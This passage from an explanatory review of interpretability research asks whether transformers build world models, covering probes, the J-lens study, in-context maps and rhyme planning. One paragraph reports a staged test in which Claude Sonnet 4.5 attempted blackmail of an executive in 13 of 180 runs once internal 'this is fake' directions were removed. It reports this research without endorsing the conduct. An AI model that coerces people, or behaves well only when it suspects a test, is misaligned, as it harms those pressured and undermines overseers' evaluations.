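*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives a partial explanation. The network was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the result often had errors but still implied exactly the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network and say it protects the network from its own errors. Here it looks like a failure to separate boards that differ. The two readings are compatible,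 since grouping states by their legal moves helps with the original task and may hinder a new one.

The labelling task may also partly explain the low scores. If an experimenter assigns labels by coin toss, two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to get opposite labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents each square separately would tend to give similar boards similar labels, and would score lower as a result. Most questions people would ask about an Othello board don't have random answers.

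Training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When the researchers taught networks to say which player had more discs on the board, a network already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. The Othello-trained network also did better at judging how the black discs were spread between the top and bottom halves of the board. It had evidently learned something about the board that it could reuse, but only with further training. That is closer to flexible deployability than the probe's scores suggest.

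### Three changes to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had not found Newton's law. They started with its input, for which Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Tokens begin training with random vectors, so neighbouring bins are at first no more related than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

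It had done so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances well has little chance of finding a law that depends on them. To see what would help, the researchers trained small transformers on simple waves, with D training tokens and V bins. The error in the learned layout was roughly

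1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Using fewer bins reduces this error but makes the predictions coarser.

Liu and colleagues first dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this too and found that it worked less well. Liu's team found that this was because a network uses its own predictions as input when it predicts a whole orbit, so small errors build up. The simulated planet often fell into its sun or flew off into space.

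The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong input. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

These two changes produced Kepler's model, not Newton's. When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes read the measurements of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network seemed to fit an ellipse to those positions and continue along it.

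For the third change, the researchers let the network see only the two latest positions. If r now stands for the planet's position instead of its distance, and the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration that the force causes. Two positions are enough to predict the third, but they are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse. The probes now read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), while the figure for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

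So transformers can learn something much more like Newton's physics than the earlier result suggested, but whether they do depends on small choices about the input. The new evidence is also weaker than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe could therefore find much of the force in any network that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next, whether or not the network computes a force as a separate step. Every planet in this experiment also orbits the same sun, so the network had no need to learn how the force depends on mass. Finally, Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, which show that the force can be decoded from the network, while Vafa's team had required the network to use the force when it learns a new task.

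The third change also depended on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations, and a scientist studying an unknown process would have no such guide. If she relied on prediction error, she would let the network see more of the past, because the networks that did so predicted the orbits more accurately, and those networks fitted ellipses.

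## What is found inside language models trained on text

Researchers could check the taxi network against a map of Manhattan, but nobody can list everything a model trained on ordinary text might represent. The first studies therefore looked at small parts of the world with a known layout, such as colours, places and dates. More recent studies try to find out what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for.

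### Colours, places and dates

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for English colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The models, which included BERT, had only processed text. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. The match was far from perfect, and it was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

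Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did something similar for geography and history on a much larger scale. They fed tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines into Meta's Llama-2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion weights. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and looked for the matrix W that makes

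‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term measures the probe's error. The second penalises large values in W, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents in the data. For places around the world that the researchers had left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of about 0.91. Within New York City it explained less than half of the variation. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, which suggests that the coordinates already have a roughly linear form.

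### What a successful probe may be reading

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) had already introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's success is its own work. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Then they set a control task, in which every word has a fixed label chosen at random. A language model can't contain those labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. They measured

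selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were much more selective than the hidden-layer probes many researchers were using.

A geography probe can't have memorised the locations of places left out of its training, but it might have learned little more than a rough position for each country. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out whole countries. The probe then tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. So the model seems to contain some of the layout, while the probe supplies part of the conversion into latitude and longitude.

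Neither check rules out that the model took its layout from counts of which words occur together, and neither shows that the model uses the layout. *More than Correlation* (2023) tested whether models use such a layout by editing the activations of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The edits affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geographical knowledge. This is causal evidence that the models use the layout, but it would be stronger if moving a city on the internal map had changed the model's answers to fit the new location.

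### Days on a circle

Dates fit on a line, but days of the week don't, because Sunday is next to Monday as well as Saturday. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange them in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k sits at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving forward a day means turning by about 51 degrees. The months form a similar circle with 12 points. The researchers found these circles with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for groups of related features, so they didn't have to tell the method to search for days.

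The researchers then gave models questions such as which day comes four days after Friday. When they moved the representation of Friday to another day's place on the circle of days, the answer tended to change to match, so the models use the circle to answer. The circle is also a small representational space, in which distance corresponds to the number of days between two points. However, the experiment doesn't show that a model gets from Friday to Tuesday by moving around the circle, since it could read the starting day off the circle and look up the answer.

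### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the whole path from a question to its answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Superposition makes the model's neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for its feed-forward parts. The substitute produces similar output from features that are mostly inactive and easier to label. For each prompt, they held the attention weights at their original values and calculated how much every active feature contributed to later ones. This gave them a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

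When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these make "Austin" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and inserted features from other prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" when given California's features and "Constantinople" when given those of the Byzantine Empire. The prompt never names Texas, so the model must have represented the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

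The graph leaves out much of the model's computation. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms for what the features miss. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered a small fraction of what the model does. The swaps are more reliable evidence than the graph because the researchers made them in the original model. They show that the Texas features matter, but not how much else contributes to the answer.

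### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's next large study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. They can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations that play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

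They began by looking for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. If someone slightly changes the activations at one position, the final vectors change there and at later positions, which makes some words more likely. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

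They then turned any activation vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Averaging removes most effects specific to one text and leaves the words that the activations generally make the model more likely to output, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels and produces a ranked list of words.

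The J-lens also gives each word a direction in activation space. Vectors built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Its contents began to make sense about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly reflected the next token.

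### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens list partway through, although the prompt doesn't contain the word. The researchers then exchanged spider and ant:

h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

The v's are the two directions, and the c's measure how strongly each is present in h. If spider has strength 5 and ant has strength 1, the edit gives spider strength 1 and ant strength 5 and changes nothing else. After the edit, the answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

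Swapping spider for ant took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping 8 for 6. If the spider direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Intermediate results also appeared before the answer when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7: the top entry in the J-lens list was first 21, then 42 and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping a planned rhyme changes the words that lead up to it.

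In another test, the researchers derived a direction for each unspoken step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When the researchers swapped the outside part but kept the J-space from changing in response, the figure fell to 6 per cent. A probe may therefore get most of its signal from activity that has little effect on the answer.

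Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same representation for different tasks. When they replaced its representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave China's answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. These results are weaker than suggested by Anthropic's summary, which says that representations in the J-space can be used flexibly for many tasks. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They tended to fail where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

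### The same information, used and unused

In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. Before the swap, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and afterwards it named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all these tasks. The J-space therefore contained a decodable record of the language that had no effect when the model continued the text, so the model must have relied on some other record to keep writing in Spanish.

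Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters are in each line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. This is a little like the change Karmiloff-Smith described in children, from knowledge that works only within a routine to knowledge they can also talk about. But the model makes the change within a single prompt, and it doesn't form a new theory.

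Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On mathematical word problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

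The J-space can also contain the model's assessment of its situation. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for such words. The edit also made the model much less likely to write that the scenario was a test, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from removing the hidden assessment and how much from the missing text.

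The J-space was already present and affecting answers in a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so predicting text seems to be enough to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's reasoning goes through the J-space, or that it reproduces the brain's workspace, which depends on loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. They regard the J-lens as an approximation. It can name only concepts that have a single token, and some of its lists make no sense.

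The J-lens's most important limitation for the question of world models is that it produces a list of words without the relations between them. Someone who reads about a cat under a table and a dog on a chair knows which animal is where. The J-lens might list all four nouns without showing which belong together. The model may well represent those relations too, but the J-lens can't reveal them.

### Replications and objections

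Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. One was Neel Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind, who had also worked on Othello-GPT. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says he is convinced that models have a shared store for intermediate results, but is less sure of the finer claims about its structure.

Nanda considers a simpler explanation of how models answer the two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. In that case, swapping Paris should work about as well as swapping France, even in the middle layers. It didn't in Claude, which makes the explanation unlikely there. But when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer consistently worked better,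 so their result doesn't show that Qwen goes through an intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

Tests on Qwen succeeded for several languages and for misspelled words but failed for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. For ambiguous sentences, the J-lens lists also included Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Suppressing these tokens' directions made the model more likely to miss a pun or fail to recognise a poem. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, so the J-lens may overlook similar representations in models whose vocabulary is mainly English.

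Evidence from smaller models is mixed. The public code repository *JLence* reports a reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older model.

*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, a newsletter article, reports objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. One is that the older logit lens method, which applies the matrix W directly to the activations, without J, already finds much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Hoel also says that open models don't divide clearly into early layers, a workspace and output layers. Nanda saw a similar division in Qwen, but with four or five bands and less distinct boundaries. These are good reasons to doubt that the workspace is a well-defined region, but they don't explain away the effects of the swaps.

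Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the discovery a landmark in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were initially puzzled that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, since human working memory holds three or four, but many of the 25 turned out to be words describing the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and usually one or two in a single layer.

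### The grade each study reaches

| Study | What it examined | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Colours | Decodable |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Places and dates | Decodable |
| *More than Correlation* | Places | Causally used, on limited evidence |
| Engels and colleagues | Days and months | Causally used |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Unstated steps towards an answer | Causally used |
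| Gurnee and colleagues | Concepts the model could name | Flexibly deployable, for some concepts |

The last grade rests mainly on the swaps of France and Spanish, in which one edit changed the answers to several different questions. The model used the same representation for each question without further training, whereas the Othello and Rubik's cube networks needed more training to take on new tasks. But these were familiar kinds of question, and the model could answer them by looking up facts about France or Spanish. The experiments didn't require it to work out how a situation would change, or to plan a journey using its knowledge of where places are.

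## Can a transformer build a new representational space?

When researchers swapped France for China inside Claude, they worked with concepts the model had learned before it saw the prompt. Ana had no map of her city when she arrived, so she had to build one. A transformer could acquire a new space like hers during training, or build one in its activations while reading a prompt. Training takes many examples, but its results last. A model already in use normally isn't being trained, so its ability to handle something unfamiliar depends heavily on what it can build from the prompt.

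### Circles for clock arithmetic

Training can produce new spaces, as the taxi network's map of Manhattan shows. Researchers understand the process best in a simpler case, clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Grokking*, Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on problems like this. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes between 3 and 5. One network, trained to divide on a clock with 97 hours, answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on questions it hadn't seen. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

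Neel Nanda and another group of colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in between, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. The trained network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that emerges during training. It adds b by turning through the further angle wb, for which it uses a formula from school trigonometry and its counterpart for the sine:

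cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five more hours add 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or two o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, for the right answer. One circle would not be enough, because with k = 1 an answer next to the right one would score 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

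The circles formed well before the network could solve new sums. It had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circles gradually formed while the network still failed at new sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed the memorised answers. Training favoured the circles because it penalised large weights, and the circles need smaller weights than a memorised table does.

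This space is new in the full sense the claim requires, because the tokens had no meaningful distances between them before training. But the network built it by training on fewer than 4,000 sums thousands of times, and someone who picks up an unfamiliar device can't learn to use it that way.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can build a space from a prompt alone. The researchers placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving each time to a neighbouring word, and wrote down the words they passed. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, received only this list, with no mention of a grid, and had to predict the next word.

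The researchers averaged the activations for each word over the latest part of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short prompt, the plot looked jumbled, but as the walk grew longer, the words formed the grid. The same thing happened when the researchers arranged words on a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. They had put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of the ring. The two words were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but were on opposite sides by layer 26.

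A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the vectors matched the hidden layout. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between linked words. Dividing by the same sum for all pairs gives a normalised version, which a model can't lower just by shrinking every distance:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a ring, and their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If linked words sit side by side, the squared lengths of the four links add up to 4. The six pairs of words also include two diagonals, each with a squared length of 2, so the total for all pairs is 8 and the energy is 4/8, or 0.5. If two neighbouring words swap places, two of the links run along diagonals, and the energy rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Vectors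 unrelated to the ring would have an energy of about 0.67.

In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly. The structure therefore formed before the model gave good answers, as it did in clock arithmetic.

A model could also predict the next word by copying, since any word that followed "apple" earlier in the list can follow it again. If the hidden layout has n words, the chance that a given word has already appeared in a prompt of l words is

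1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a ring of 50 words, that comes to 64 per cent after 50 words. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which didn't match this curve or a similar one for a model that needs to see a word twice before copying. This rules out the two simplest forms of copying, though perhaps not every form.

In a small intervention, Park and colleagues also shifted the activations for the last word of the walk to another word's position on the map, changing only the two or three strongest directions. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position in 57 per cent of cases with two directions and 68 per cent with three, compared with 17 per cent without the edit. So the model uses the map to continue the walk, although the researchers stress that the map explains only part of the predictions.

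The map may have a less impressive explanation. Words that are neighbours on the grid also tend to be neighbours in the list. If attention merely mixed some of each word's vector into the vectors of the words that follow it, the vectors of linked words would grow more alike and the energy would fall. The grid would then appear in the activations as a by-product, without the model learning anything about the layout that it could use elsewhere.

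Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, made copying harder. Each of the 16 places on their grid stood for four words of one type, such as animals or foods, and at each step of the walk the prompt showed one of the four at random. They also left out certain pairs of words. For example, the list might never go from "rain" to "bread", even though other nature words led to other foods. On the missing pairs, Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) still rated words from neighbouring places above the rest, though less clearly than on pairs that appeared in the prompt.

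The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of pairs. But it had learned before the prompt that bread and cheese are both foods, so it only had to learn which categories were next to each other. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the activations for successive words followed a straighter path as the prompt grew longer, which may make the next step easier to predict. When the model instead had to answer questions from a few examples, such as naming a country's capital, the path through its answers did not straighten in the same way. They concluded that models have different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule. They didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show whether the straighter path helps prediction.

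### Maps that the model can't use

A map that helps a model continue a walk may not help it do anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it has no causal effect on the model's response there. To find out whether maps built from a prompt are inert or can be used flexibly, they tested three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and one version of OLMo 2, another open model.

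The first test made a very small change to the original task. The models reliably continued the walk when it appeared at the start of their own answer. They did much worse when it appeared in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. The maps in the activations were about equally good in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues then devised a task that requires a map. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of an unstated rule. If the rule is to move two places down the grid, for instance, one example might have "city" as the input and "wing", the word two places below it, as the output. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models got about 40 per cent right, whether the rule involved one step or two.

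That is less impressive than it sounds. For the one-step rule, a model that named any word next to the input in the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time. For the two-step rule, the six examples and the new word used up 13 of the 16 words, so a model that chose at random among the other three would also be right a third of the time.

To check whether the models had failed because they couldn't work out the rule, the researchers replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was typically much higher, and on the four-by-four grid some models got more than 75 per cent right. So these models could apply the rule to a map they had been given, but not to the one in their own activations. The vectors for words in the examples also matched the grid less well than the vectors for the same words in the walk, so the process may have broken down because the map did not carry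 over to the examples, where the models needed it.

A reasoning model might get round this by working out the grid in its chain of thought. Lepori and colleagues gave walks of 1,500 words to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models had almost no trouble applying the rule when given the coordinates. They could also usually tell that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, though the marking was lenient enough to accept a description that put every word in the wrong place.

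More reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse when the researchers cut its reasoning short, but Flash sometimes did far better with no reasoning at all. Lepori and colleagues tentatively suggest that without a chain of thought, Flash had to rely on the map in its activations, which may have been more accurate than its written reasoning.

### Worked puzzles from other worlds

Newer models do much better, and some of the improvement comes from showing them how the task works. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 worked puzzles before the real one. Each worked puzzle had its own walk, its own examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. The words, all names of fruit, were in different places each time, so a model couldn't copy its answer from an earlier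 puzzle.

The researchers studied three open Qwen3 models most closely, on five layouts that included square and triangular grids. Accuracy rose with worked puzzles for every model on every layout. It rose even when none of the worked puzzles used the real puzzle's layout.

The obvious explanation would be that the models had learned to draw better maps, but they hadn't. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that reduces each word's vector to a point z, with two coordinates for most layouts, and estimates the chance that words u and v are linked:

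p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how close two points must be to count as linked. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a linked pair above an unlinked one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, the score was 0.78 without worked puzzles and 0.76 with 16. The worked puzzles did not make the map more accurate, and the normalised energy hardly changed.

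But the map moved when worked puzzles were added to the prompt. In the last layer, a probe trained on prompts without worked puzzles scored only 0.66 on prompts with 16, while a probe trained on prompts with 16 scored 0.74. Each probe picks out a plane in the activation space. The planes for prompts with no worked puzzles and with 16 had an overlap of 0.19, on a scale from 0 for planes at right angles to 1 for identical planes. The overlap between the planes for 16 and 32 was 0.88. The words kept roughly the same positions relative to one another, so the model had much the same map in a different part of its activations. Matsutani and colleagues think later steps can read it more easily there.

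To find out whether the models used the map, they tried to erase it. If Π projects a vector onto the map's plane and h̄ is the average vector for all the words, each edit replaces a word's vector h with

h − Π(h − h̄)

This leaves the word with no position of its own in that plane. Traces of the map remained elsewhere, so the researchers trained a new probe and erased its plane too, 20 times in all. As a control, they made edits of the same size in random directions. The figures below show how much each edit lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the four-by-four square grid. A figure of 0.1 means the probability fell by roughly a tenth.

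| Qwen3 model | Map erased, no worked puzzles | Random edit, no worked puzzles | Map erased, 16 worked puzzles | Random edit, 16 worked puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 14 billion weights | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Without worked puzzles, erasing the map in the smallest model did less harm than a random edit of the same size, as expected if the model was not using the map. With 16 worked puzzles, erasing it did about twice as much harm. Across three models and five layouts, adding worked puzzles increased the harm from erasing the map, relative to random edits, in all 15 comparisons. The increase was statistically significant in 12.

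The evidence is weaker than that sounds, because much of the change comes from the random edits doing less harm. In absolute terms, erasing the map did more harm with worked puzzles in only eight of the 15 comparisons. The comparison with random edits is fair, since a control is meant to allow for general changes in how fragile a model is, but the effects are small. But the experiment may understate how much the models rely on the map, because a new probe could still find much of it after 20 rounds of erasure.

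### How much of the gain is elimination?

Worked puzzles could also teach a model to rule out words that the examples have already used. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the walk in the real puzzle, which destroys most of the information about the grid. The Qwen3 models still did almost as well. The researchers accept that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement. It doesn't account for all of it, because the models also became better at choosing among the three remaining words.

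Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, showed the clearest gains. The researchers told them to answer without explanation and turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. With 32 worked puzzles, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 per cent right. All three models did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the walk, so they must have been using information about the layout. Since they could do little reasoning in text, they probably held most of this information in their activations.

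The two best pieces of evidence come from different models. The researchers could inspect the maps inside the small models, but those models answered largely by elimination. The commercial models seem to use the layout, but nobody outside the companies can look for a map in their activations.

Matsutani and colleagues also tried the method on more practical tasks. Worked examples from other websites helped models choose the next click on a new site, and examples from other games helped them find legal Othello moves. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. However, the researchers scored the share of squares coloured correctly, and copying the input would score over 50 per cent. They didn't look for maps in any of these tasks, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing what a good answer looks like.

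### How new is the space?

A language model's training data includes many tables, calendars and chessboards, so the model may only be attaching new labels to a grid template it learned in training. Some evidence fits this. The reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested did better when told that the words formed a grid of a certain size and that the rule moved from one position to another, though they still made mistakes.

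The worked puzzles with other layouts are some evidence against the template explanation, because they helped even though they couldn't supply the right template. But the main experiments in all four studies used lines, rings or regular lattices. A better test would use a layout that is unlikely to be in any model's training data, with dead ends and odd shortcuts like those of a real city. If the map comes from attention mixing the vectors of neighbouring words, it should form there too, since mixing needs no template. Using the map to answer questions about the layout would be a harder test.

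Even a successful map of an irregular layout would be only modestly new, because it would just put familiar words in new places. It would be more like the volunteers' space of cartoon birds than a child's first grasp of exact numbers.

Old meanings can also get in the way of new ones. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. In Llama's activations, the two strongest directions still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But given a long enough prompt, the model followed the scrambled order well. The old meaning accounted for more of the variation in the activations but did not control the answers. Similarly, a small share of Claude's activity had most of the effect on its answers.

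### When the prompt ends

Ana still has her map after a night's sleep, but a transformer's map of the fruit lasts only while the walk is in its prompt. The next conversation starts from the same weights, with "apple" back near "orange", so the model has to build the map again.

Written notes could solve part of this problem. The Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when they had a list of coordinates, so a system that worked out the coordinates once and saved them could use the map whenever it was needed. This would also avoid the problem of inert maps, because the information would be in the text. The difficulty is producing the list, which the reasoning models of 2025 seldom seem to have managed for a grid.

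Developers can also change the weights. Matsutani and colleagues point to recent methods that train a model on its responses to a richer prompt, so that it can later respond the same way without that prompt. They hope their results will help explain how abilities move from the prompt into the weights, but they did not test whether a map is preserved in the process. The clock network shows that weights can hold a new space, but it learned only one task and trained on the same sums thousands of times. A model in use would have to learn from a single walk through an unfamiliar place without damaging what it had already learned.

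## Can a transformer predict ahead within its representations?

When her bridge closed, Ana tried out the next one in her head before she left home. She needed a map for that, but she also had to work out where each step would take her. Transformers make predictions all the time, but training teaches them a different kind:

p(next token | text so far)

Ana used a transition model, p(s′ | s, a), which gives the result of an action whether or not anyone takes it. A language model might learn from travel diaries that people turn back at closed bridges. It could then predict the next words of such diaries well without being able to work out where Ana would end up if she climbed over the barrier. But next-token training can also teach a model some consequences of actions as a by-product, as it did with the taxi network.

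To look ahead, a network has to chain several such steps and let the result affect what it does first. Researchers have therefore studied tasks in which an early choice depends on a later one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the line more often ended in "habit", and the words before it changed to suit. In 25 other poems they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per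 cent of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

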